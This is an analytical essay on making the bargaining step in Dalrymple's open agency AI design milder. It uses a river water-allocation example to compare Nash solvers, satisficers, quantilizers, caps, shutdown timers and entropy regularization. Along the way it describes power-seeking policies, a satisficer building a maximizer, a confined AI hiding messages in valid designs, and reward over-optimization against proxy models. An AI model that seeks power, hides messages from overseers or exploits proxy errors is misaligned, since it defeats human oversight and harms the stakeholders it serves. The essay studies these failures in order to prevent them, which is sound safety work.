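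The weights here apply to the stakeholders' own modelled utilities, so saying that the choice maximizes a weighting of them is more than the trivial point that an observer can invent a score to fit any choice. Dalrymple's design also trains policies on such weightings, so a strong search has already pushed the candidates towards the frontier before the solver runs.

A more serious limitation is that the weighted-sum argument proves only that the solver leaves no available improvement unused, not that the result is extreme. If the safety check allows only modest policies, the best of them is modest. The safety check would then limit how ambitious the policy could be, and the floor would still mostly determine how stakeholders share the gains.

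Without lotteries over policies, the feasible set isn't convex, so the chosen policy may not maximize any weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. The solver still maximizes the product of their gains over the status quo, so it doesn't optimize any less hard.

### What happens to policy F

F gives the city a gain of 600 and the farmers a gain of 500. The product is 300,000, compared with 360 for D, so Nash's rule picks F. F is also the best policy for each side, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and sum rules pick it as well. The floor does not rule F out, because F exceeds it by a wider margin than any other policy.

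A satisficer used in place of the solver would accept any policy that gives each side a gain of at least 10. It would accept B, C, D and F without ranking F above the others, and reject A, E and the status quo. The status-quo floor is the same kind of threshold, with the required gain set at zero. But a satisficer stops at the first policy that meets the threshold, while the solver compares all the policies that meet it and takes the best.

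Both procedures can accept terrible gambles once F is available. Suppose F works only 15% of the time and otherwise ruins both sides, giving each a utility of 0. The expected gains are 56 and 41. This gamble clears the satisficer's bar and even a floor that applies to each policy separately, because a policy's utility is an average over its outcomes. Its product of gains is 2,296, so Nash's rule prefers it to D. The doubtful number is the city's utility of 640 for F. On a scale where ruin is 0 and the status quo is 40, it means that the city would accept almost a 94% chance of ruin for the remaining chance of F. Few people have such preferences, so a model that produces this number is probably wrong about outcomes far from ordinary experience.

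One weakness of satisficing is that the agent may throw away value for no reason. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes an agent that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If it finds a policy worth 0.98, it may equally well choose a mixture of that policy and about a 3% chance of an outcome worth 0, because the mixture still has an expected utility of about 0.95.

A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximizer, or build one, if it expects the maximizer to clear the bar. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* explains why this works in only one direction. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches the bar, so an option with higher expected utility is never less acceptable to it. It may therefore always choose as a maximizer would, but a maximizer may not settle for every option a satisficer would accept. On the river, a policy that sets up a separate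 planner to maximize the water supply and gives it control of the pumps could easily clear a bar of 10.

Quantilizers have the same problem. *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* describes a quantilizing system that must build a monitor to recognize code for training large language models. If the system does this by writing machine-learning code that itself maximizes something, the maximizing now happens in that code. A bargaining solver has this problem too if the policy it chooses can train other agents, as the top-level policy in Dalrymple's design does.

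### Distance from ordinary conduct

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far a choice departs from a trusted distribution. If P is the trusted distribution and Q is the distribution of a procedure's choices, then

KL(Q‖P) = sum over policies x of Q(x) × log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

This measure takes the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the procedure raises or lowers each policy's probability relative to P, then averages it over the policies the procedure picks. It is 0 bits if the procedure copies P, and infinite if the procedure can pick a policy that has zero probability under P.

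Suppose a study of human water managers gives this trusted distribution for the river: 40% for the status quo, 30% for A, 10% each for C and D, 8% for B and 2% for E. F has a one-in-a-million chance, taken from the status quo's share. Before anyone discovers F, the Nash solver returns its usual mixture of D and B, which diverges from the trusted distribution by 2.8 bits. Once F is available, the solver picks it with certainty, and the divergence rises to 19.9 bits. If human managers had a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing F, the divergence would be 29.9 bits. It has no upper limit because the solver doesn't use the trusted distribution.

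A quantilizer can raise any policy's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, so its divergence from the trusted distribution can't exceed log₂(1/q), which is 2.3 bits when q is 20%. Suppose it ranks the river policies by the product of gains and counts anything below the floor as zero. The top fifth of the trusted distribution then consists of F, D, B and a fifth of C's share. The quantilizer draws D about half the time, B 40%, C 10%, and F about once in 200,000 draws. Its divergence is 2.1 bits with or without F.

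The satisficer's divergence depends on how it searches. If it draws from the trusted distribution until a policy clears the bar, it behaves exactly like a quantilizer with q at 28%, and its divergence is 1.8 bits. If it looks at F first, it takes F, and its divergence is 19.9 bits, the same as the Nash solver's.

KL divergence can also be small when one policy has become far more likely. If a procedure follows the trusted distribution 99% of the time and picks F the other 1%, its divergence is only 0.12 bits, even though F has become 10,000 times more likely. This matters for training on human feedback, which *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) still calls the dominant approach, because such training usually uses a KL divergence to penalize moving away from the reference model. A quantilizer gives a much stronger guarantee because it limits how many times more likely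 each policy can become.

That promise depends on how good the trusted distribution is. If the human managers often chose policies that gave them control over their neighbours' water, a quantilizer would do so too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many decision rules tend to seek power, and includes quantilizers among the rules it analyses.

### When the score is slightly wrong

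Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits a system's true performance into an observed score and a hidden part that the designers left out. The people whose behavior supplies the trusted distribution must lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only subtract from the score, the quantilizer's bound applies, and a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average through the hidden part.

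For the river, suppose that the trusted managers' policies do 1 point of hidden harm on average, counting both sides together. A quantilizer with q at 20% would then do at most 5 points of hidden harm on average. But nobody knows which policies cause the harm, and F could cause all of it. Since managers choose F once in a million times, F would then do a million points of hidden harm, and a solver that picked F for its modelled gain of 1,100 points would cause all of that harm.

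The table compares the four procedures under these assumptions. The Nash solver uses an ex post floor. The satisficer's ranges run from the most cautious search to the least cautious.

| Procedure | Choice before F | Choice once F is available | KL divergence, before and after (bits) | Largest hidden cost once F is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of total utility, no floor | E | F | 5.6, then 19.9 | 1,000,000 |
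| Nash solver with the floor | 7/8 D, 1/8 B | F | 2.8, then 19.9 | 1,000,000 |
| Satisficer with a bar of 10 | B, C or D | B, C, D or F | 1.8 to 3.6, then 1.8 to 19.9 | 3.6 to 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 20% | mostly D or B | the same, with F about once in 200,000 draws | 2.1, then 2.1 | 5 |

The Nash solver does better than a plain maximizer while only ordinary policies are available, because the floor excludes E. Once a policy becomes available that benefits both sides enormously on paper, the two behave identically.

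Carey also shows that the quantilizer loses its advantage if the hidden part can add to the score without limit but subtract only a bounded amount. Pure imitation of the trusted conduct or pure optimization then gives a better guarantee. If the hidden part can do unlimited good or harm, only imitation gives any guarantee. The case for quantilizing therefore assumes that the score errs mainly by overlooking bad effects, which is plausible for drastic policies.

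Carey tested the idea in three simple computer games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score fell over. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play, beat the maximizing agent in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 1% did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. These experiments are weak evidence about a controller that runs a river, because they were small and, as Carey points out, the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer.

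A solver that behaves well on the modest policies, A to D, could still fail at F for reasons that no earlier test would reveal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the real goal, and suggests that they tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. In the last, adversarial behaviour defeats the proxy, and if that behaviour comes from the system's own search, it won't appear until the search is powerful enough. *Embedded Agency* also acknowledges that quantilizing leaves a gap, because someone has to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk.

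The quantilizer's caution also means that it will almost never choose F, even if F really is wonderful. That may be acceptable for a river, but Dalrymple wanted a system that could end the period of acute risk from AI, and in *A list of core AI safety problems* he accepts that this will require dangerous capabilities. Ordinary human conduct contains few policies that would end that period, so a quantilizer based on it might be safe but useless.

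### Neither maximizing nor satisficing

One solution might be the milder optimization that a commenter on davidad's 2022 post hoped to get from proofs over a credal set. The commenter wanted a method other than satisficing or meliorization. Arbital defines meliorization as keeping the current policy until one with higher expected utility turns up, and had already listed finding a better alternative as an open problem. The new method would have to suit agents with limited computing power. An agent using it should at least approve of building successors that work the same way, and ideally not prefer any other kind. It would also help if the level of optimization were adjustable.

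The commenter's example is a policy that must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and have no other large-scale effect. A proof must show that the policy does this with fairly high probability under every model in the set. The hope is that whatever a dangerous AI tries to hide, at least one model will expose it, so the dangerous policy fails in the worst case. The models must also keep enough ordinary probability for sensible policies to pass. The commenter told Dalrymple that much of the work is in striking this balance, and that if it can be done, a much smaller example should show it.

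Worst-case reasoning can lead a controller to optimize mildly in at least one setting. In the river example, the planner scores each policy by its total gain and drops E because of the floor. It also assumes that the hidden cost, which averages at most 1 point over the trusted distribution, falls wherever it would do the most damage. Choosing D for certain guarantees 38 − 10 = 28, since D could carry a hidden cost of 10 points. B alone guarantees 27.5, and F alone could lose about 999,000. The planner does best by choosing at random, with D 56% of the time, B 44% and F one time in 180,000, which guarantees 33.3.

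This is a quantilizer with q at 18%, although nobody programmed the planner to quantilize. The planner spreads its choices because its worst-case result gets worse if it makes any policy much more likely than trusted people do. Carey credits Taylor with the general result that when the hidden part has an upper limit but no lower limit, the strategy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer.

This is suggestive, but it isn't the demonstration the commenter wanted. The planner above needs a trusted distribution, and the open agency design has only a credal set of rival models of how the world works. If those models disagree much more about F than about D, the worst case will favour D. They might well, because people have far more data on ordinary water management than on moving rivers. But if F looks good in every model, a planner that maximizes the worst case will choose F, so the credal set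 will have made the planner more careful but won't have made it optimize less hard.

No toy example of the new kind of optimization seems to have appeared in public by October 2026. The closest proposal was "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a small game with a credal set as its world model, which Kolly and Segerie listed among the early research projects in 2023. One of them later wrote that nobody had built it after two years. Another reader, who had studied the underlying mathematics for half a year with one of its developers, had no idea what such a game could be. Someone else guessed that it meant simulating the design's safety checks inside a video game, and later reported that ARIA had issued a funding call for exactly that. Such a game could test the safety checks without showing whether the policies that pass them are mild. The online index *Mild Optimization* lists separate work, such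 as Dumas and Heitzig's *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (October 2023), which gives an agent a target level to reach.

The designers limit the controller's ambition by means other than the bargain. Kolly and Segerie describe the deployed policies as having "ambition boundedness", which comes from respecting the boundaries of existing entities, as well as limits on where they act and how long they run. Dalrymple lists bargaining and power-seeking as separate problems, and the listed remedies for power-seeking change the score itself, by capping it and by penalizing departures from the status quo.

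## Ways to make the bargaining step milder

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* doesn't explain how Dalrymple's limits on power-seeking combine with the bargain. The limits change the planner's score, while the solver compares the stakeholders' own modelled utilities. If a limit applies only during the search for policies, the solver chooses from milder candidates but still takes the most rewarding one. Suppose the search produces twenty policies and the limits fail to restrain one of them. That policy will probably have the largest predicted gains, so the solver will probably choose it.

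A limit is much sturdier if it strikes policies off the list or changes the utilities that the solver compares.

### Capping the scores

Dalrymple wants tasks to be bounded, meaning that a planner can realistically find a plan that gets the highest possible score. The score should have an upper and a lower limit, or just record whether a catastrophe happened. It should cover the whole course of events, including the controller's actions, because otherwise the ends may always justify the means. Even a yes-or-no score gives the controller a reason to gather power, since in an uncertain world more power can always raise the chance of success a little. He therefore caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. A plan with a 98% chance of supplying clean water then scores as well as one with a 99.99% chance.

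To apply this to the bargaining step, designers would have to cap each stakeholder's modelled utility before running the solver. The table shows the effect in the river example, where the drastic policy F gives the city 640 and the farmers 540.

| Caps (city, farmers) | Largest product of gains without F | Product for F | Solver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 361 | 300,000 | F |
| 70, 62 | 361 | 660 | F |
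| 61, 58 | 360 | 378 | F |
| 60, 58 | 360 | 360 | tie between D and F |
| 55, 55 | 225 | 225 | tie between D and F |

F loses its advantage only once D reaches both caps. Each cap, 70 for one side and 62 for the other, is the most that side could get from any ordinary policy, but no ordinary policy provides both at once, and F does. Setting safe caps requires finding a point that ordinary policies can reach for everybody together, which is most of what bargaining involves.

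The design also needs a rule that chooses D when D and F tie. If the solver breaks the tie with a coin toss, it picks F half the time, and if it compares the uncapped utilities, it picks F every time.

Compensation can also bring F back. Suppose the fishing village joins with a cap of 60, and the city can give it water point for point. D leaves the salmon alone and the village at 40. The best ordinary compromise, a mixture of B and D with water transfers from the city, has a product of about 2,270. Under F the village falls to 15, but the city can give it 45 points and still have 595. That is far above the city's own cap, so the transfer doesn't reduce the city's gain as the solver counts it. Everyone reaches their cap and the product is 7,200, so the solver chooses F, which wipes out the salmon.

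The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to a policy's average or to each outcome. The gamble in which F works 15% of the time and otherwise ruins both sides has averages of 96 and 81, so capping the averages at 60 and 58 leaves it tied with D. Capping each outcome before averaging reduces the gamble's value to 9 and 8.7, well below the floor.

Capping only each year's outcome creates the problem that Dalrymple's 98% is meant to solve. Under D, the farmers get 70 in wet years and 10 in drought years, which come one year in five. With each year capped at 58, their average falls to 48.4. If F gives them more than 58 every year, it scores 58 and beats D because it is more reliable. A second cap of 48 on the average gives both a score of 48, so they tie again.

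### Penalizing divergence from the status quo

The easiest plan to find may involve an unacceptable amount of control, so Dalrymple also subtracts a penalty for divergence from the status-quo trajectory. Suppose D scores 5 on divergence and F scores 500, and the designers subtract one point of each stakeholder's utility per unit of divergence. The city's gain under F falls to 100 and the farmers' to 0, so F's product is zero, while D's is 15 × 13 = 195. At half that rate, F still wins by 87,500 to 271. Under Nash's rule, then, the penalty does little until it cancels some stakeholder's whole gain.

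The penalty also makes the result depend on the stakeholders' units again. Doubling every number in the farmers' model shouldn't change the result under Nash's rule, but it raises F's product to 100 × 500 = 50,000, and the solver goes back to picking F. A hard limit, such as a ban on any policy with a divergence above 50, avoids this problem because it removes F before the solver runs, whatever scale the stakeholders use.

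Either version needs a definition of divergence. A commenter on Dalrymple's list asked for one, pointing out that anything the controller does to achieve its goals will have countless knock-on effects. Dalrymple did not give one in the thread.

### Uncertainty about people

A divergence penalty gives the controller a reason to keep the world on its expected trajectory, so it would do better by stopping farmers from trying a new crop. Dalrymple's remedy is to make the credal set deeply uncertain about human decisions, with a wide range of possible behaviour and no probabilities attached. He argues that leaving people alone is then the most effective way to limit the largest possible divergence. The reasoning seems to be that the controller can't rely on pressure to keep people on course if it can't predict how they will react.

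This uncertainty lowers the guaranteed utility of any policy that depends on what people do. F requires households to leave the upper valley, and in some models they refuse. D may depend on farmers irrigating at night when the controller asks, and in some models they refuse too. But a policy that takes over every pump depends on people much less than one that asks for their help. Worst-case reasoning could therefore favour F, unless the divergence limit or the rule against violating people's boundaries counts the loss of control as a harm.

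Dalrymple also allows stakeholders to bargain with different world models. A stakeholder whose model predicts human behaviour in detail would see large gains in a campaign of persuasion that other models can't evaluate. Dalrymple concedes a related misuse, in which someone removes the uncertainty and models how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. The uncertainty therefore has to be a non-negotiable requirement for every stakeholder's model.

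### The shutdown timer

The scoring function used to train the policy includes a shutdown timer, so nothing that happens after the time limit counts toward the controller's reward. Dalrymple said in the comments that the policy should also care "quite a lot about gracefully shutting itself down on time". The time limit makes power-seeking less attractive because any benefit has to come before the deadline.

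Suppose F takes twelve years to build and the term is ten years. Within the term, F brings only floods and construction, so both sides fall below the floor. But the stakeholders' preferences can extend past the term. A farmer who wants to leave her land to her children cares what it is like in year thirty. If her preference model includes this, the solver will count F's later benefits even though the controller's own score doesn't.

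Ending the preference models' scoring at year ten fixes this but leaves out later losses. A policy that empties the aquifer might give the city 75 and the farmers 70 for ten years and leave dry wells in the eleventh. Its product is 35 × 30 = 1,050, so it beats D. The design would need a separate check on the state of the valley when the term ends. The timer also doesn't stop a controller that can build F in a year, which is a serious gap if the coalition chooses a term of decades.

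### Satisficing before the bargain

Another option is to satisfice first and bargain only among the policies that pass. With the same bar of 10, F still passes and Nash's rule picks it, while A and the status quo, the two mildest policies on the list, fail. The bar doesn't restrain the solver if the solver then compares every policy above it.

### Drawing from trusted conduct

The solver could instead give way to a lottery. It takes a trusted distribution of policies, discards every policy that breaks anyone's floor, and draws one of the rest with the probabilities in their original proportions. Let P be the trusted distribution and p the share of it that meets all the floors. A policy that meets them has probability Q(x) = P(x)/p, and every other policy has probability 0. For any cost that is never negative, adding up over the policies gives

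expected cost under Q ≤ (1/p) × expected cost under P

This is the quantilizer's bound with p in place of q. In the river example, only E breaks a floor, so p is 98% and the draw is very mild. It returns the status quo 41% of the time, and the average gains are 6.7 for the city and 6.1 for the farmers. If each side must gain at least 10, p falls to 28%. The average gains rise to 19.3 and 17.1, almost as good as D's, and F comes up about once in 280,000 draws.

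Unlike a quantilizer's q, which designers choose, p depends on the stakeholders. Suppose there are 20 floors and a trusted policy meets each one half the time, independently of the others. Then p is one in 2²⁰, and 1/p is 1,048,576, so a disaster that happens once in a million trusted policies could become almost certain. Each added floor doubles the selection pressure, so a larger coalition can have fewer permitted policies and a weaker guarantee about the one it gets. Real floors are rarely independent. Two farmers with the same needs lower p only as much as one would, while people with opposed interests can lower it much faster.

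The factor of a million assumes that the trusted distribution leaves out doing nothing. Doing nothing always meets a status-quo floor, so if it makes up 40% of the distribution, p can't fall below 40% and the bound can't exceed 2.5, however many stakeholders join. But with the same 20 floors, the draw then returns anything else only about once in 700,000 tries.

A designer can take back control of the pressure by limiting the number of draws. The program draws k policies from the trusted distribution, throws out those that break a floor, runs the ordinary Nash solver on what remains, and does nothing if nothing remains. A policy's chance of reaching the solver is at most k times its trusted probability, so

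expected cost ≤ k × trusted cost + the cost of doing nothing

In the river example with k = 10, D reaches the solver in 65% of runs and F in one run in 100,000. Adding stakeholders makes the program more likely to do nothing but doesn't weaken the bound. Of the arrangements considered here, this one seems best at limiting ambition while keeping a real bargain, although it is only as good as the trusted distribution.

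Drawing from the trusted distribution has one more attractive property. Write P* for that distribution after the policies that break a floor have gone. For any procedure Q that always meets the floors,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P*) + log₂(1/p)

The first term on the right is zero only when Q is P*, so the lottery stays closest to trusted conduct among all procedures that always meet the floors. davidad has suggested something similar for outcomes. He worried about a controller that locks the world into a single "least-harmful path", and proposed comparing its results with those found by keeping only the cases where the goal is met. This measure penalizes every additional fact that the controller forces to be true.

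### Rewarding randomness

Dalrymple has also proposed entropy regularization, which rewards a system for spreading its choices widely. He was concerned that a malicious AI confined to a secure computer could prove that a design is safe and still hide instructions in details that don't affect safety. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, the choice among them can carry a 10-bit message, whereas a single valid design leaves no room for one. He thought a leak of perhaps 2 bits a day might be acceptable.

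Real problems usually have far too many valid solutions for such a limit, so he wants to train the system to choose among them with as little bias as possible. He would use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce options with probability proportional to their reward instead of producing only the best one. He hopes to prove a limit on how far the system's behaviour strays from the average of all correct behaviours, but says he hasn't worked out the details.

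The mathematics connects this idea to the lottery. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets* (2024) recounts recent proofs that training a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves a similar equivalence between a GFlowNet method for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for leaving a reference model. With a penalty of strength T, the best choice of probabilities is

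Q(x) proportional to P(x) × e^(score(x)/T)

If the score only records whether a policy meets the specification, with an infinite penalty for failure, this is the lottery over trusted policies that pass. With a plain entropy bonus there is no P, and every passing policy is equally likely. In the river example, that gives F a one in six chance. Entropy alone protects against hidden messages but does very little to limit ambition. Dalrymple expects GFlowNet training to penalize complicated designs as well, but that would help against F only if F is complicated, and it may not be, since "take over every pump" is a short instruction.

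The KL version can also soften the bargain itself. If the score is the natural logarithm of the product of gains and T is 1, each policy's probability is proportional to its trusted probability times its product of gains, and F has a probability of 0.3%. If T is one half, the product is squared and F's probability rises to 78%. There is no fixed limit on how much likelier F can become, because that depends on how large its modelled gains are.

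The GFlowNet results are about training methods, and none comes from a test of a controller with several stakeholders. davidad wrote that he would like to fund an experiment on hidden messages by the end of 2025, modelled on studies in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave. The experiment would have fit naturally into the machine-learning effort that ARIA dropped that year, and no results seem to be public.

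The random draw also has to come last. If a GFlowNet supplies a varied set of policies and the solver then picks the best one, the variety is lost. The solver would have to use bargaining to set how much each stakeholder should get, and a random draw would then choose among the policies that deliver those amounts.

### Target ranges

Aspiration-based designs suit that division of labour. Their goals are target ranges, with no reward for exceeding the upper end. If both sides on the river aim for a utility between 50 and 70, then B, C and D qualify. The upper limit rules out F, whereas a cap would only leave it tied.

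Dima and colleagues' algorithm meets its targets in expectation, so a policy that sometimes chooses F can still satisfy them. A lottery that draws F one time in 30 and the status quo otherwise gives the city 60 and the farmers 56.7 on average, well within the range. The protection therefore depends on keeping F out of the algorithm's reference policies.

A range of utilities also doesn't restrict the means the controller uses. The controller could move the river, seize the pumps and pour away the surplus until the city has exactly 60 and the farmers 58. To prevent this, designers could add ranges for the means, such as the number of pumps under the controller's command. Each new quantity requires only one more reference policy. The hard part is knowing which quantities to track, which is the old problem of listing side effects in advance. Dima and colleagues suggest also using the slack for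 caution, since a planner that doesn't have to maximize can choose the more cautious of two actions that both keep the target within reach.

### What mildness costs

If the models are right about F, a controller held to D gets the city only 3.3% of the gain it could have had, and the farmers 3.6%. Both figures are below the 5% of unconstrained AI's value that the safe route must yield in Dalrymple's game-theoretic model. In the ARIA thesis, he estimated that verified systems would actually reach about 20% of that value, but he expected people to believe they would reach only 6%, even after a successful programme.

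Caps don't stop the controller from working, but strict divergence limits, worst-case assumptions about people and long lists of floors can, because they all push it towards the status quo. Dalrymple expects doing nothing to be the most likely failure, though he thinks some valuable tasks avoid it. His example is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a tightly structured script. He admits that tasks like this may not be enough to end the period of acute risk.

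The remaining problem is political. At caps of 60 and 58, one more point for the city is enough to make the solver choose F outright, and the farmers would have no reason to object, because their own model puts F at 540. The review step makes this worse, since stakeholders could see in the reports how much they lose under the cap, and each new term gives them another chance to raise it. The programme invites such discussions. Its notice on Find a Tender, the British government's site for public contracts, lists "acceptable risk thresholds" among the subjects for collective deliberation. That is the democratic way to set a threshold, but it lets people whose models all favour removing the cap decide whether to keep it. They have a reason to keep it only if they doubt the 540 figure.

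## Errors in the preference models

The solver checks the farmers' floor using only numbers from their preference model, including the figure of 540. A proof that a policy meets the floor therefore protects the farmers only if the model describes them well.

Suppose the farmers would really have a utility of 60 without the controller, but the model puts it at 40 because the elicitors never asked about the spring flood. The flood now enriches the fields for free, and it would stop under any of the controller's policies. The solver measures gains from 40 and chooses D, perhaps with a small chance of B. D gives the farmers 58, which is 2 less than they would have had without the controller. Among the five ordinary policies, only C, which gives them 62, leaves them no worse off. D passes the proof checker because the checker also compares 58 with 40.

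Only errors in the estimated gain over the status quo matter. A model that understates the farmers' utility by 20 points under every policy, including the status quo, still estimates every gain correctly. Errors are more likely to cancel like this for policy A, which resembles the status quo, than for policy F, which nobody has ever lived under.

### Random error and safety margins

Preference models contain errors even when people answer honestly and never change their minds, because elicitors can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose these errors are independent across stakeholders and normally distributed around zero with a known standard deviation, and that nobody has any other information about the true gains. If a policy's modelled gain for each stakeholder is one standard deviation above the floor, each has an 84% chance of truly clearing it, and the chance that all n stakeholders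 do is 0.84 to the power n.

| Stakeholders | Chance that every floor truly holds, with a margin of one standard deviation | Margin needed for a 95% chance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 million | 3.3 |
| 1 million | practically zero | 5.3 |

For the floor to hold for real people, designers have to require a modelled gain well above zero. If errors are normally distributed, this margin grows slowly with the number of stakeholders, because large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are more common than that, the margin has to be much wider.

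In the river example, a 95% chance that both floors hold requires a margin of 1.95 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each side's estimated gain must be at least 9.8 points, and B, C and D all qualify. With 8 points, the margin is 15.6 and only D qualifies, but little is lost because the solution without a margin was already mostly D. With 10 points, the margin is 19.5, D falls short by a point and a half on the farmers' side, and the status quo remains. The loss from requiring a margin can therefore jump from almost nothing to the entire gain. Halving the standard deviation would avoid this, but takes about four times as many questions.

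F passes all these margins because the model predicts a gain of 500 points for the farmers. To block it, the designers would have to recognise that the error for F is far larger than the error for D, with a standard deviation above 256 points. F would still pass if they used a single error estimate for the whole model, based on questions about ordinary policies.

### What a search does to random error

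The calculation above assumes that someone picked the policy without looking at the models. But a solver picks the policy because its modelled gains are high, and some of those gains are high only because of errors in the models.

Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 policies that would each leave everyone exactly as well off as the status quo. According to one stakeholder's model, the best of them will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than the status quo. With a million such policies, the best will look about 4.9 standard deviations better. A single such policy has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of looking more than 3.3 standard deviations better, but a planner with 1,000 of them has nearly a 40% chance of finding one that does.

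Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit on this effect. If a system picks the best-scoring of K candidates, and the errors have variance v and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, then

expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v × ln K)

apart from any error that applies equally to every candidate. For 1,000 candidates the limit is 3.7 standard deviations. The winner's true value can fall short of the best available candidate's by at most twice that on average.

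Designers can correct for the search by widening the margin to cover every candidate. With 100 stakeholders, the margin must be 3.3 standard deviations for one candidate, 4.9 for 1,000 and 6.1 for a million. Alternatively, they can discount the modelled gains using what they know about the pool of candidates. If true gains in the pool centre on zero and vary as much as the errors do, on average half of any modelled gain is error. A policy modelled as one standard deviation better than the status quo for each of ten stakeholders then has about a 6% chance of truly clearing all ten floors, rather than the 18% calculated without the discount.

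### Over-optimization in experiments

Researchers have studied this effect mostly in language models, where a learned reward model serves as the preference model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they optimized a system harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the problem also occurs in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in systems that pick the best of several answers.

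The 2023 experiments found no clear rule for how much more optimization a larger set of human choices would support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) looked for one. A gold model with 70 billion parameters compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the results. They then had the proxies pick the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, which had 8,192 answers each, and scored the picks with the gold model. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold score for any N.

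That peak rose very slowly as the amount of data grew. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than that the rise was slow. The pattern still held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

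Their theory gives a reason. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K (in natural logarithms), no method can achieve an average gain above

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The attainable gain grows with K until K reaches the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. After that, more optimization can't help and can do harm, because the system is optimizing against the proxy's errors. The theory's method compares a limited set of answers pair by pair and picks the best of those that fit the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, that set has 774 answers. By the square-root law, 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

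Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For a quantilizer, this means the fraction q shouldn't be much smaller than one over the number of relevant comparisons. Human managers would pick F once in a million times, so choosing it would require about a million relevant comparisons. A bargaining solver has no KL budget.

These experiments use a single gold model instead of several stakeholders with floors, and they have no human judges. Picking the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of about 11.6 bits, well below the 19.9 bits needed to get from the managers' ordinary conduct to F. The experiments probably understate the problem for a powerful planner.

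### Shared errors and ensembles

A bargain with several floors offers some protection from worthless policies. Suppose five stakeholders' models have independent errors, and a policy passes only if each model scores it at least one standard deviation above the status quo. A worthless policy passes one model 16% of the time and all five about once in 10,000 tries. Among 1,000 worthless policies, the chance that any passes all five is about 10%.

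This protection depends on the errors being independent, but the same elicitors question every stakeholder, and the same world model predicts what each policy will do. If the world model overestimates rainfall in the upper valley, all five stakeholders seem to gain from any policy that stores water there. About 15 of the 1,000 worthless policies get through when each pair of models has an error correlation of one half, and about 159 when the errors are identical.

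Correlated errors are common among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made mistakes on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the nine were statistically equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

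The same reasoning applies if designers build several models of one stakeholder and average them, which is the usual form of an ensemble. In Afrin and Shihab's account, the average of J models with error variance σ² and average correlation ρ has an error variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors are independent, the variance of their average falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for training on an averaged reward, which under fairly mild assumptions approaches the ideal at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.39, nine models reduce the standard deviation by only about a third, and no number of models could reduce it by more than about 37%. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward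 models, an ensemble of four reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

Comparing the preference models with each other can reveal only the errors they don't share. If every model gives a new canal a score of 10 points, the canal may really be worth 10, or it may be worth nothing and every model may have the same error. The scores are identical in both cases, so agreement doesn't show that the models are right, even when there are many of them.

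Detecting errors that all the models share takes outside evidence about what people want, and this evidence contains errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if designers check the models against one imperfect measure of true quality, random errors in that measure look exactly like a mistake that all the models share. In theory, two measures with independent errors solve the problem. In a check with two measures from different model families, their rankings agreed moderately on school mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21), which are more like questions about how people want to live. A useful certificate would also have needed around 100,000 pairs of answers, while one based on 80 pairs was valid but too loose to be informative.

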